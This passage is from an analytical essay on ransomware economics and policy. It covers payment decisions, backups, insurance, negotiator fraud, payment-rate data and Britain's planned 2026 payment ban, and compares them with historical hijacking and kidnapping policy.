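| Lost business | $2,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Ransom | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,300,000 |

Paying saves the company $700,000. It would be the cheaper choice at any ransom below $1.2 million, the value of the six days saved. If the decryption program fails, the company has wasted $500,000 and still needs ten days, but paying is worthwhile on average as long as the program has at least a 42% chance of working.

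The company's calculation covers only its own losses, so it ignores an externality, the harm to the next victim. If the ransom helps pay for another attack on a similar company, that company also loses $1.3 million. Paying therefore leaves the two companies worse off overall if it has more than about a 54% chance of causing one extra attack.

Baltimore turned down a $76,000 ransom demand in May 2019 and had spent more than $5.3 million on recovery by August. Atlanta refused to pay $51,000 in 2018 and spent about $8.5 million. Comparing these totals with the ransoms can exaggerate the extra cost of refusing, because cities that pay also have to investigate the attack, remove the intruders and secure their systems. Paying was routine by 2019, but some cities refused on principle, and that summer the US Conference of Mayors resolved not to pay ransoms.

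### What happens when everyone reasons this way

Laszka and colleagues built a model of the wider problem. Organisations choose how much effort to put into backups, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack and how much to demand. A victim pays if

r ≤ L / b

where r is the ransom, L is the cost of losing data permanently and b is the effort it put into backups. For example, if L is $1.2 million, an organisation with a backup effort of 4 will pay up to $300,000. Doubling its effort to 8 lowers that to $150,000, because it has less unsaved data to lose. Better backups therefore reduce what an attacker can earn, and if enough organisations have them, the attacker gives up.

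No single organisation has enough reason to make the backups needed to deter an attacker, because it pays for its own backups while everyone shares the benefit. The researchers simulated 100 identical organisations at different backup prices. When backups were very cheap, everyone made them often and the attacker stayed away. At somewhat higher prices, the organisations would all have been better off acting together to deter the attacker, but acting individually, they cut back on backups and were attacked. At higher prices still, complete deterrence was too expensive, but organisations still made too few backups, which led to more attacks and larger ransoms.

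This is the main source of the "sizable gap" the researchers found between what organisations choose individually and what would be best for them as a group. The gap remained even when the simulated organisations gave full weight to future losses, so procrastination alone could not explain it.

The model's parameters are illustrative, so it can't show how big the gap is in reality. It also assumes that an attack interrupts business for the same time whether or not the victim pays. In the example above, the victim pays only to shorten the outage, and a company with complete backups would still pay if restoring from them was slow. The model also dates from 2017, before gangs routinely threatened to publish stolen data, and backups can't prevent publication. Both limitations suggest that backups alone would deter gangs less than the model implies.

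Laszka and colleagues ask whether the law should penalise organisations that pay. They point to research on terrorist kidnappings, in which concessions led to substantially more kidnappings. But they also see a moral dilemma when a hospital's patients or a power plant are at risk. (Britain and other governments later took up payment bans, as more victims began to refuse.)

### Does insurance feed ransomware?

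Fabian Wosar, chief technology officer of the antivirus company Emsisoft, told ProPublica that cyber insurance was "what's keeping ransomware alive". He described an insurer that pressed a client to pay a ransom of about $100,000 because restoring from backups would have taken weeks and the policy covered lost revenue. Another insurer named some of its customers on its website, and attackers hit three of them. These anecdotes show that insurance can encourage payment, but they don't establish how often it does.

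This accusation combines three claims, and the evidence differs for each. Insurance might make victims more likely to pay, make them pay more, or lead criminals to target them.

Experts disagree about whether insured victims pay ransoms more often. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) found this division in interviews with 65 specialists and attributed it to differences between attacks. Insurance can give a victim the money to pay, but it can also cover the cost of recovering without the criminals' help. Which effect matters more depends on how long the outage lasts and whether the gang has stolen sensitive data.

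*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, examined 382 attacks between 2019 and 2022 that victims had reported to the Dutch police or taken to a response firm. It analysed separately whether victims paid and how much. Insured victims did not pay more often than uninsured ones, but when they paid, the ransom was 2.8 times as large, after adjusting for revenue and other factors. A later analysis of the same incidents by some of the same researchers also found no evidence that insurance raises the payment rate.

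The decision to pay depended most on whether the victim could restore its data. University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports that organisations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. Victims who hired a response firm paid more often, though this may be because companies call in experts for severe attacks.

Ransomware victims paid 40% of the time when the attackers had stolen data and 25% when they had not, according to Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* After the researchers controlled for other differences between the victims, data theft no longer had a clear effect on whether they paid, but it greatly increased how much they paid.

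The effect of insurance on the size of ransom payments is less certain than a single figure suggests. The Record reports that 28% of 430 victims paid, or about 120 organisations, and fewer still were insured. Their payments varied widely, with an average of about €431,000 and a median of €35,000. Companies with especially valuable data may also be more likely both to buy insurance and to pay a lot.

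If the estimate is roughly right, insurance helps criminals even though it does not lead more victims to pay. Suppose a third of paying victims are insured and each pays 2.8 times as much as it would without insurance. A gang's income from the same number of payments would then rise by 60%, making some attacks profitable that would otherwise lose money.

Insurance could in theory have the opposite effect. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models a firm whose policy makes it easier to hold out but also gives it more money to pay with. If attackers can see the policy, they know the firm can hold out, and they demand less. If they can't, this advantage weakens, and a firm short of cash may pay more than it would have without insurance. Attackers sometimes find a copy of the policy on the victim's network, but they may treat it more as evidence of how much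 the victim can pay than of its ability to hold out.

Kidnap insurance suggests that insurance need not drive up ransoms. Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, has studied how a small group of insurers at Lloyd's of London manages kidnappings. They share information and use specialist negotiators who bargain slowly, because a quick, generous payment for one hostage raises the price of the next. Shortland has compared this with ransomware, where insurers have found it harder to maintain such discipline. By 2019 dozens of insurers were competing to sell cyber cover, so each had less to gain from keeping ransoms low for everyone. Slow bargaining is also expensive for a client losing $200,000 a day.

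Insurers responded in 2019 that their clients decided whether to pay, and that insurers worked to prevent attacks. Lake City's account casts doubt on the first point, but the second became more convincing when insurance claims rose. The insurance broker Marsh reported that cyber insurance prices in the United States more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021. Many insurers began to refuse customers who lacked tested backups or a login step beyond a password. In May 2021, the French insurer AXA said it would stop selling new policies in France that reimbursed ransoms.

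Higher prices by themselves just spread the cost among customers. Better backups are more useful, because in the Dutch data victims who had them were much less likely to pay. Insurers were well placed to demand better backups, since they saw many attacks and could refuse to cover careless firms. But they became strict only after they had lost money themselves, as one would expect of companies that bear only part of the harm.

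Some victims also discovered that their insurance covered less than they thought. In 2019, Jackson County in Georgia had to pay a ransom of about $400,000 itself, although its insurance covered a lawyer and credit monitoring. The food company Mondelez and the drug company Merck had to sue their insurers over damage from NotPetya, a destructive program resembling ransomware that Western governments blamed on Russia's military. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war.

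### Whom the negotiator works for

A victim under attack has little time to check the people it hires and can't easily judge their work. A negotiator paid a share of the ransom gains when the client pays more. One paid according to the discount has a reason to exaggerate how bad the first demand was. Even a negotiator on a fixed fee has a reason to settle quickly and take the next case, and a firm that depends on an insurer for referrals may put the insurer's interests first.

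Some companies hid the ransom payments from their clients. In May 2019 ProPublica reported that two data recovery firms, Proven Data and MonsterCloud, claimed to unlock files with their own technology but often paid the attackers instead. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged MonsterCloud's owner, Zohar Pinhasi, with fraud. According to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), he secretly paid criminals more than $8 million and charged clients more than $19 million. In one case he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and billed the client $150,000. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, clients who hired the company to avoid funding criminals funded them without knowing it.

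A negotiator can do more damage by joining the attackers. In November 2025, prosecutors charged Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin with attacking companies, and in March 2026 they identified a third man, Angelo Martino. Martin and Martino had been negotiators at DigitalMint, an Illinois firm that helps ransomware victims, and Goldberg had managed incident response at another company, Sygnia. In 2023 the three became BlackCat affiliates and attacked five American companies. One, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million, and the attacks also led to the leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

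Martino had also betrayed DigitalMint's clients. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that five organisations he represented paid BlackCat a total of $75.3 million between April and September 2023. He told the gang how much their insurance covered and the most they were willing to pay, and took a cut of the ransoms. In messages that DigitalMint and one client, a hospitality company, could read, he pleaded that the company was losing money and offered $1 million. On his instructions, his accomplice replied that the gang knew how much the company could pay and that it should contact its insurer. The company paid nearly $16.5 million.

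The case shows how much a ransom depends on what each side knows. Ryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can only estimate how much the victim would pay, and that this uncertainty is one of the victim's few advantages. Martino took away that advantage by selling inside information to the gang. To the client, a gang with inside information would have looked much like one that was good at bargaining.

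All three men pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months that July. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* lists about $10 million in seized assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat. DigitalMint said it had not known about the crimes and had fired Martino as soon as it learned of the investigation. It declined to say whether it had refunded the clients he betrayed.

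Nobody knows how common such betrayals are. CyberScoop calls the case extreme and rare. But in *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that a senior Justice Department official said investigators had heard rumours of misconduct for years, and that Magnus Jelen, an executive at Coveware, said gangs had long tried to build direct relationships with negotiation firms. According to a court filing described in TechSpot's *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers* (2026), BlackCat ran a separate chat for intermediaries.

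Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the human negotiator with a program. The victim and the gang would each enter a price limit, and the program would use encryption to work out whether a deal is possible without revealing either limit to anyone else. That would protect a client from a negotiator like Martino. But the gang would have to agree to use the program, and a gang with a paid informant would have little reason to agree.

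## 2021 to December 2026: Victims and governments turn against paying ransoms

When Lake City's council approved a ransom in 2019, national governments mostly left such decisions to victims and their insurers. That became harder to defend after an attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, the company found that a gang called DarkSide had locked its business computers. It shut its pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for five days. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran out.

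Colonial quickly paid 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million at the time. The gang's decryption program worked so slowly that the company relied largely on its own backups. The FBI recovered most of the bitcoin a month later, but by then the attack had hurt millions of drivers, who had no say in the company's security. American officials began to treat ransomware as a threat to national security as well as a problem for businesses.

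### Governments begin to restrict payments

The US Treasury warned in 2020 that paying a sanctioned gang could be illegal. In September 2021 it discouraged all ransom payments and promised more lenient treatment to victims who promptly told the police. Sanctioned gangs have almost certainly received ransoms, but by early 2025 no government had punished anyone for paying them, according to *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (2025), MacColl, Mott and Ellis's account of a workshop at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

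Several governments then ruled out payments from public money. The United States brought together about 30 countries in the Counter Ransomware Initiative in October 2021, and two years later its members declared that national government bodies should not pay ransoms. The declaration does not bind companies or local councils. A North Carolina law that took effect in 2022 goes further, barring state agencies, local governments and public schools from paying attackers or negotiating with them. Florida banned payments by its agencies, counties and cities the same year, so Lake City could no longer legally pay a ransom as it had in 2019.

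Australia considered a wider ban after criminals stole the data of 9.7 million customers of Medibank, a health insurer, in 2022. Medibank refused to pay, and the criminals published details of customers' abortions and addiction treatment. The government decided to collect information before banning anything. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours.

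### How many victims still pay

Coveware, a negotiation firm, and GuidePoint, a security company, publish the share of their own clients who pay. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* covers Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives the equivalent figures for GuidePoint. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates the share of all victims who pay, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

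Others ask victims directly. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that had suffered an attack in the previous year. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn’t stop cybercriminals* describes a survey of 953 security professionals by Proofpoint, another security company.

| Source | Victims counted | Earlier payment rate | Latest payment rate |
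|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients | 85% (early 2019) | 23% (third quarter of 2025), then a new low in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Coveware | Its clients facing data-only extortion | n/a | 15% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Chainalysis | Victims in general, estimated | 78.9% (2022) | 28.8% (2025) |
| GuidePoint | Its negotiation clients | 50% of 18 (third quarter of 2025) | Just under 21% of 29 (third quarter of 2026) |
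| Sophos | Surveyed organisations whose data was encrypted | 26% (2020) | 48% (2026) |
| Proofpoint | Surveyed organisations hit by ransomware | n/a | 54% (2026) |

The company records show a steep fall, while Sophos shows a rise. Much of the difference comes from which victims are counted. Sophos calculates its rate only for organisations whose data attackers encrypted, a group that shrank from 76% of attacks in the 2023 survey to 56% in 2026. Organisations that stop an attack before encryption have little reason to pay, but they are excluded from the calculation behind Sophos's 48% figure.

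Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all surveyed victims who paid after encryption. It was 35% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 27% in 2026. So the Sophos data also show a recent fall, to a level close to what Chainalysis and Coveware report. (The calculation leaves out anyone who paid although nothing had been encrypted, but only 2% of the attacks in 2026 involved extortion without encryption.)

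A payment rate can also fall because the mix of attacks changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 35% of a firm's clients pay when their data is locked and 15% pay when criminals have only stolen it. If data-only cases grow from a fifth of the total to three-fifths, the overall rate falls from 31% to 23%, even though clients in each situation are as willing to pay as before. Groups that specialise in data theft accounted for a large share of Coveware's cases in mid-2026, so this effect probably explains part of its record-low payment rate.

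Each source has other weaknesses. GuidePoint's 21% represents about six paying clients, and two more payments would have made it 28%. Its clients also tend to have suffered severe attacks, which makes victims more likely to consider paying. Chainalysis can count only payments it has linked to criminals, and it finds more over time. It first estimated total payments for 2024 at $813 million, then raised the estimate to $892 million. The drop in its payment rate from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025 may therefore shrink.

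The surveys reach victims who never hired a negotiator, but their answers are hard to check. Proofpoint found that 93% of US victims paid, well above the 72% that Sophos found in 2026 among local and state governments, the sector that paid most often. Overall, the evidence supports a real decline in the share of victims who pay since 2019. Perhaps a quarter of all victims now pay, though those with locked data pay much more often.

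### Fewer payments have not meant fewer attacks

The number of victims that ransomware gangs claimed to have hit rose by 50% in 2025, Computing reports. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 75% more than a year earlier.

But gangs often take down the names of victims who pay, so a falling payment rate makes these lists longer. If gangs attack 100 organisations and list only those that refuse to pay, the list has 50 names when half pay and 75 when a quarter pay, a 50% increase with no extra attacks. The fall in the payment rate among GuidePoint's clients, from 50% to 21%, would lengthen the lists by 59%. Those clients are too few and too unusual for an exact correction, but the true growth in attacks is probably well below 75%.

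Gangs' income has also fallen less than the share of victims who pay. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, and expects the figure to pass $900 million as it finds more payments. The typical payment it saw rose more than fourfold, to nearly $60,000. Among Coveware's clients, the average payment almost tripled in one quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments raised the average. Many came from law firms, which paid a group called Silent Ransom whose members had sometimes entered the firms' offices posing as IT staff.

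Gangs can also accept a lower success rate if attempts become cheaper. GuidePoint's report describes one attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against print-management servers and broke into 395 organisations, at least 11 of them within 26 seconds. Hinton adds that GuidePoint expects more losses at firms once too small to be worth a human attacker's time.

### Why more victims refuse

Better defences are one reason for the decline. In the Sophos surveys, the share of attacks that victims stopped before any encryption rose from 21% in 2023 to 41% in 2026. Backups also helped, since 66% of victims whose data was encrypted restored it from backups in 2026, up from 54% a year earlier. But backups can't explain the whole decline, because the figure was higher in 2022, at 73%.

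Victims have also learned that paying a ransom doesn't ensure that stolen data is deleted. A company can test a decryption program it has paid for, but it has no way to check that a gang has deleted its data. Police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to destroy. Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, paid $22 million in 2024 after an attack by an affiliate of the BlackCat gang. The gang's leaders kept all the money and disappeared. The affiliate still had the data, and another gang soon demanded a second ransom for it.

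The same thing apparently happened to customers of Klue, a software company that stores its clients' sales information. A new group called Icarus stole millions of records from Klue in June 2026, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted. It then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data. In the Proofpoint survey, 37% of organisations that paid a ransom received a second demand.

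Coveware concludes that bad outcomes are more common than advisers tell their clients. The company now belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and benefits when firms prepare to recover without paying. But the conclusion runs against Coveware's interest in arranging payments, and cases like Klue's support it. Coveware also says large companies have grown tired of these thefts because criminals often steal the same customer data more than once in a year. When that happens, paying to suppress one copy achieves very little.

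Victims still pay to keep some kinds of data from being leaked. The group ShinyHunters received an average of about $600,000 from victims whose payments investigators could trace in 2026. Another group, Clop, stole mostly engineering files from about 71 companies, and GuidePoint could not confirm that any of them paid. Regulators and customers react more strongly to leaks of personal data than of product specifications.

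### Britain's plan of December 2026

Britain now intends to ban some victims from paying ransoms. The idea of a ban gained attention in early 2024, when Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for one. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, proposed a partial ban in January 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead. The plan then seemed to stall. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, a 2026 opinion article, noted that the ban was missing from both that year's first government cyber plan and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws.

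The government revived it on 3 December 2026. Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) sets out the main measures:

- Public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils may not pay ransoms. Neither may operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs.
- Medium-sized and large businesses must report ransomware attacks. CNA adds that they will have 72 hours from discovering an attack, and must also tell the authorities if they pay.
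- The government will spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services.

The government will put the first two measures in the National Security Bill, but gave no timetable for it. It calls the ban the first of its kind. North Carolina and Florida already ban payments by public bodies, but this ban would apply nationally and also cover privately owned infrastructure.

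The announcement left out many details, and the government promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan with further measures the following week. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the announcement did not explain how the ban would be enforced. The announcement also did not mention the government's July 2025 proposal to require businesses outside the ban to notify officials before paying. According to a BBC report cited in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, the ban will also cover data-only extortion, and organisations that break it could face fines.

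### The case for a ban

RUSI's Jamie MacColl told an event reported by TechInformed that the Home Office believes Britain "can't arrest our way out of the problem", because the gangs operate from places British police can't reach. Britain can, however, stop victims from sending money. A gang that expects no payment from British hospitals should prefer other targets, and will have less to invest in its next attacks. The usual precedent is a 1991 Italian law that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families.

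A ban also addresses the harm to others that a victim ignores when it pays, because it binds every hospital and council at once. Attacks on public services do more than financial damage. Murray told Parliament in *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan* that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and operations. An NHS body has named a ransomware attack as one factor in a patient's death.

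The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to its consultation favoured the ban, rising to 82% among those from public bodies and critical infrastructure. Fewer respondents, 60%, expected the ban to deter attacks on the organisations it covers. The 231 respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public.

Any loss to the gangs would be small at first. British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total, and the ban covers only some of them. The government already has a policy of not paying, and an expert quoted in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* says the British public sector "hasn't really been paying". The ban would therefore affect private infrastructure companies most.

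### Would gangs avoid banned targets?

The 38 participants in the RUSI workshop, most of them from industry, generally doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much. British police and the NCSC had found in 2023 that most gangs take whatever access they can get rather than targeting a particular organisation or sector. One workshop participant said criminals were unlikely to know which British companies count as critical infrastructure. According to Novostimira's *Лікарням, школам і електростанціям у Британії заборонять платити викуп хакерам* (2026), which relays the BBC's report, the government will tell each operator privately that it is on the list and keep the full list secret, which may make it even harder for gangs to avoid those companies.

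But gangs do make choices once they are inside a network. In the 2026 Sophos survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion, which suggests that attackers study a victim before setting a ransom. A gang inside a British hospital's network would easily learn that the hospital was banned from paying, and might then move on to save itself days of work.

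Critics also predict that gangs would turn to organisations outside the ban. Rob Knake and Sezaneh Seymour, in RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals*, give the example of a local grocer who can no longer take card payments and is much less able to cope than a power company. This objection conflicts with the previous one. Gangs that pay no attention to who their victims are will keep attacking hospitals, but they won't seek out grocers. If gangs distinguish between victims, the ban protects hospitals but shifts attacks to grocers. Either outcome would limit how much a partial ban reduces attacks across the country, though neither would make it useless.

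Lawyers and incident responders at the workshop also expected some private infrastructure owners to evade the ban by paying through foreign offices or subsidiaries. Suppliers are another gap. Jen Ellis, who helped to write the workshop report, told the BBC that an attack on a contractor can disrupt critical services, as happened to hospitals when criminals attacked Synnovis. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to cover such suppliers, and the government said in 2025 that it was still considering how to do this.

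### Hospitals that can't recover

The hardest case is a hospital that can't restore its systems. If patients might die unless it pays, ministers would have to choose between enforcing their own law and letting the hospital break it. In the consultation, 43% of respondents favoured allowing exceptions to the ban and 40% were against. Several of those in favour wanted each attack considered individually.

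Allowing ransom payments when lives are at risk would save some patients, but it would also give gangs a better chance of being paid for more dangerous attacks. A ban without exceptions avoids this incentive but risks a disaster, and the government might abandon it in the first real emergency. Gangs that expect the government to back down would have little reason to leave hospitals alone.

Faster recovery would make the choice less common. Participants at the RUSI workshop wanted more help for public bodies and small organisations before any ban, because the state offers victims very little money or technical assistance. The £90 million announced with the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban does not cover. The government's November budget set aside £154 million for cyber defence, but the announcement gives no figure for how much of this would help a hospital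 or council restore its systems.

### Whether the cost falls or only moves

The company in the earlier example lost $1.3 million if it paid the ransom and $2 million if it restored its systems from backups, so a ban on payment would raise the cost of each attack by more than half. For organisations like this one, a ban reduces total losses only if it prevents more than 35% of attacks, and nobody has shown that a partial ban can do that. If the company could restore its systems in six days instead of ten, refusing to pay would cost $1.2 million, which is less than paying. A ban would then add nothing to its losses, which is a good reason to spend money on faster recovery before banning payments.

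So far, ransomware still seems to be a large expense for victims, even as ransom payments decline. Surveyed victims spent an average of $1.7 million to recover in 2026, not counting any ransom, according to Sophos. That was 11% more than a year earlier, though well below the $2.7 million of 2024. A firm that keeps good backups, refuses to pay and budgets for three weeks of disruption still treats ransomware as a cost of doing business, though none of that money goes to the criminals.

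Governments have changed their position more than firms have. MacColl and colleagues write that attacks on hospitals and schools "have normalised what should be intolerable", and a ban on paying ransoms would make one normal response to those attacks illegal. Unlike filters and insurance, a ban targets the offenders' income, as the complaints to card networks did with spam. It would partly reverse the acceptance of ransomware. Britain has announced a ban but not yet put it into law.

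Officials could use the reporting duty to find out whether the ban works. Workshop participants preferred the duty to the ban and wanted it to come first, because nobody knows how many British organisations suffer ransomware attacks or how many pay. Just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported an attack in the past year. If both measures start on the same day, officials will have no reliable figures from before the ban for comparison.

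## Why some harms are tolerated and others are not

Britain's plan to stop hospitals from paying ransoms goes further than most governments have gone against cybercrime. Governments have mostly settled for limiting the losses from spam, robocalls and card fraud. They eventually took a harder line on some older crimes. U.S. airlines treated hijacking as a business expense for years before the government almost eliminated it, and Italian politicians eventually decided that kidnapping for ransom had to end. In both cases the state set out to end the crime rather than hold it at a steady level. Such efforts can fail, and some very deadly harms never prompt them.

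### US hijackings, 1961 to 1973

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, counted attacks on US airliners by year. Its *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) defines a successful hijacking as one in which the hijacker took control and reached his destination or objective.

| Year | Hijackings and attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 9 | 4 |
| 1968 | 17 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 |
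| 1970 | 25 | 17 |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 |
| 1972 | 27 | 8 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the successful hijackers went to Cuba. Airlines told their crews to obey, and the passengers usually came home unharmed. The journalist Brendan Koerner told the podcast 99% Invisible that each hijacking cost an airline $20,000 to $30,000, while searching every passenger would have cost millions. At that rate, the 40 hijackings of 1969 cost the industry at most $1.2 million.

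*The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how airlines therefore lobbied against any measure that might inconvenience customers. From late 1969, their ticket agents used an FAA checklist to identify suspicious passengers, who were then screened with a metal detector. In a trial, the checklist had selected only 1,268 of 226,000 people. Hijackings dropped at first, then rose again as busy agents stopped paying attention. In June 1970, Arthur Barkley, an unemployed truck driver, boarded a TWA flight at a gate where the detector was broken and demanded $100 million. TWA brought him $100,750, and the publicity inspired imitators.

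That September, Palestinian militants seized several airliners and blew up two American ones. President Nixon promised 4,000 armed guards on flights and proposed a ticket tax to pay for them. The airlines helped defeat the tax, and its defeat left as few as 800 guards for more than five million departures a year. In June 1971 a hijacker killed a passenger for the first time, after walking up to the plane without a boarding pass. A TWA spokesman asked, "How far can the airlines go?", and the company still refused to change its procedures.

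Pilots had more to fear from an armed passenger than airlines and airport operators did, and they wanted screening. According to *The securitization of air travel in the United States (1968–72)* (2024), the airlines and airport operators preferred legal measures, probably because these cost them less.

The airlines stopped resisting passenger screening after November 1972, when three men hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to CFR Education, the airline handed over part of the money and the hijackers flew to Cuba, where the authorities arrested them. Koerner told KCRW that airlines then realized one such crash could destroy their business. In December the FAA ordered airlines to screen all passengers and hand luggage from 5 January 1973.

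The only hijacking of a US airliner in 1973 took place on 2 January, three days before screening began. Passenger numbers rose that year, according to an interview published by WFSU (2013), although airlines had feared that searches would put people off flying.

In addition to screening, the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 that each would prosecute hijackers or send them back. This closed the most popular safe haven. By April 1975 the FAA had counted 103 successful hijackings of US aircraft, including private planes, and 86 of them had ended in Cuba. But at least ten of the 27 airline hijackers of 1972 had demanded money, and many of them never meant to go to Cuba. Failure alone had not discouraged hijackers. Their success rate fell from 82% in 1969 to 30% in 1972, yet there were slightly more attempts in 1972 than in either of the two previous years.

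*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes, 1977) estimates from the earlier figures that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when only 11 occurred. Screening cost an extra $194 million over those four years, or $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking it prevented. By this calculation, it was worth the money only if being hijacked did each passenger harm equivalent to at least $77,000, and possibly $219,000.

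By Becker's reasoning, the airlines' earlier tolerance therefore looks defensible. But an average cost per hijacking gives little weight to rare disasters, and the airlines changed their minds because of the risk that a plane would hit a reactor.

### Italian kidnapping and the law of 1991

Supporters of ransom bans often cite an Italian law of March 1991, which froze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families to prevent ransom payments. Magistrates had sometimes done this on their own initiative, and the law made it compulsory. Kidnapping for ransom had largely died out by the mid-1990s, so the law looks like a success.

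The dates suggest otherwise, because most of the decline came before the law. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) counts 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. They averaged 46 a year from 1974 to 1984, but only about ten a year over the next decade.

Families also kept paying. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days in 1997 and 1998 and cut off parts of both his ears. They collected five billion lire (about £1.7 million) despite the law, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. Before his release, his case and another led to public protests and a bill to make ransom payments legal again, according to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*.

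The decline has several other explanations. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, probably carried out about two-thirds of the kidnappings, and by the 1980s it could earn more from cocaine at less risk. Kidnapping had also become the speciality of a few families in one district, which made them easier to investigate. The state withdrew prison privileges from kidnappers who would not cooperate, and its forces killed four men at Luino before they could carry out a planned abduction.

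Barbieri and Mete give more weight to politics. In the 1970s, when kidnapping peaked, Italians paid it relatively little attention because political and mafia violence was so widespread. That changed with the case of Cesare Casella, whom kidnappers seized in January 1988 and held for two years. His mother chained herself in the main square of Locri, near where she believed he was, and national television broadcast her protest. In June 1989, 42 local mayors resigned in protest at the government's record on organised crime. The governing Christian Democrats were already losing support and could no longer risk looking helpless.

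This account relies on one case and on press coverage, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. But outrage did not follow the number of victims. It peaked when kidnappings had already become much rarer, though they lasted longer, averaging 99 days in the 1980s compared with 49 in the 1970s. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a general framework meant to explain why the public can react strongly to hazards that experts consider minor, and the Casella case fits it well.

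Harsher punishment may also have made the remaining kidnappings more dangerous. *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the hostage.

### Child sexual abuse material: refused but still common

Governments tolerate images and videos of child sexual abuse less than almost any other online harm. More than 170 states have joined a UN protocol that obliges them to outlaw trade in this material. US law requires companies that find it on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit.

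Many companies look for it by matching images:

1. NCMEC staff review a reported image at least three times to confirm that it shows abuse.
2. A program converts the image into a hash, a short code that identifies it.
3. NCMEC adds the hash to a list that it shares with companies.
4. A company calculates the hash of each file that users upload and compares it with the list.
5. If the codes match, the company removes the file and reports it.

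This works like a spam blocklist, but it identifies content instead of senders. It finds copies of known images but not new ones. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place, because a company that searches harder will report more. Five companies made over three-quarters of the reports. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% after a 2024 law required companies to report it. More than 1.1 million reports came from Amazon's checks of AI training data, and these contained no information that could identify an offender or victim.

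Even so, the supply is large and keeps growing. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in, 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Matching can remove each copy, but someone who has kept the file can upload it again. Users outside the United States accounted for 77% of reports, so American police often depend on other countries to make an arrest.

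Child sexual abuse images persist online much as spam does, yet nobody proposes an acceptable level of them. A firm can openly budget for card fraud, but one that openly planned to tolerate some of these images would face prosecution or public disgust.

### Road deaths: tolerated but deadly

More than 3,000 people worldwide die in car crashes every day. *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (McGee, 2026) points out that these deaths usually get little news coverage because they are so common. In 1972, the year Flight 49 was hijacked, about 54,000 people died on American roads, while hijackers killed only a few. The government still made every airline passenger go through a metal detector but left most drivers free to choose how much risk to take.

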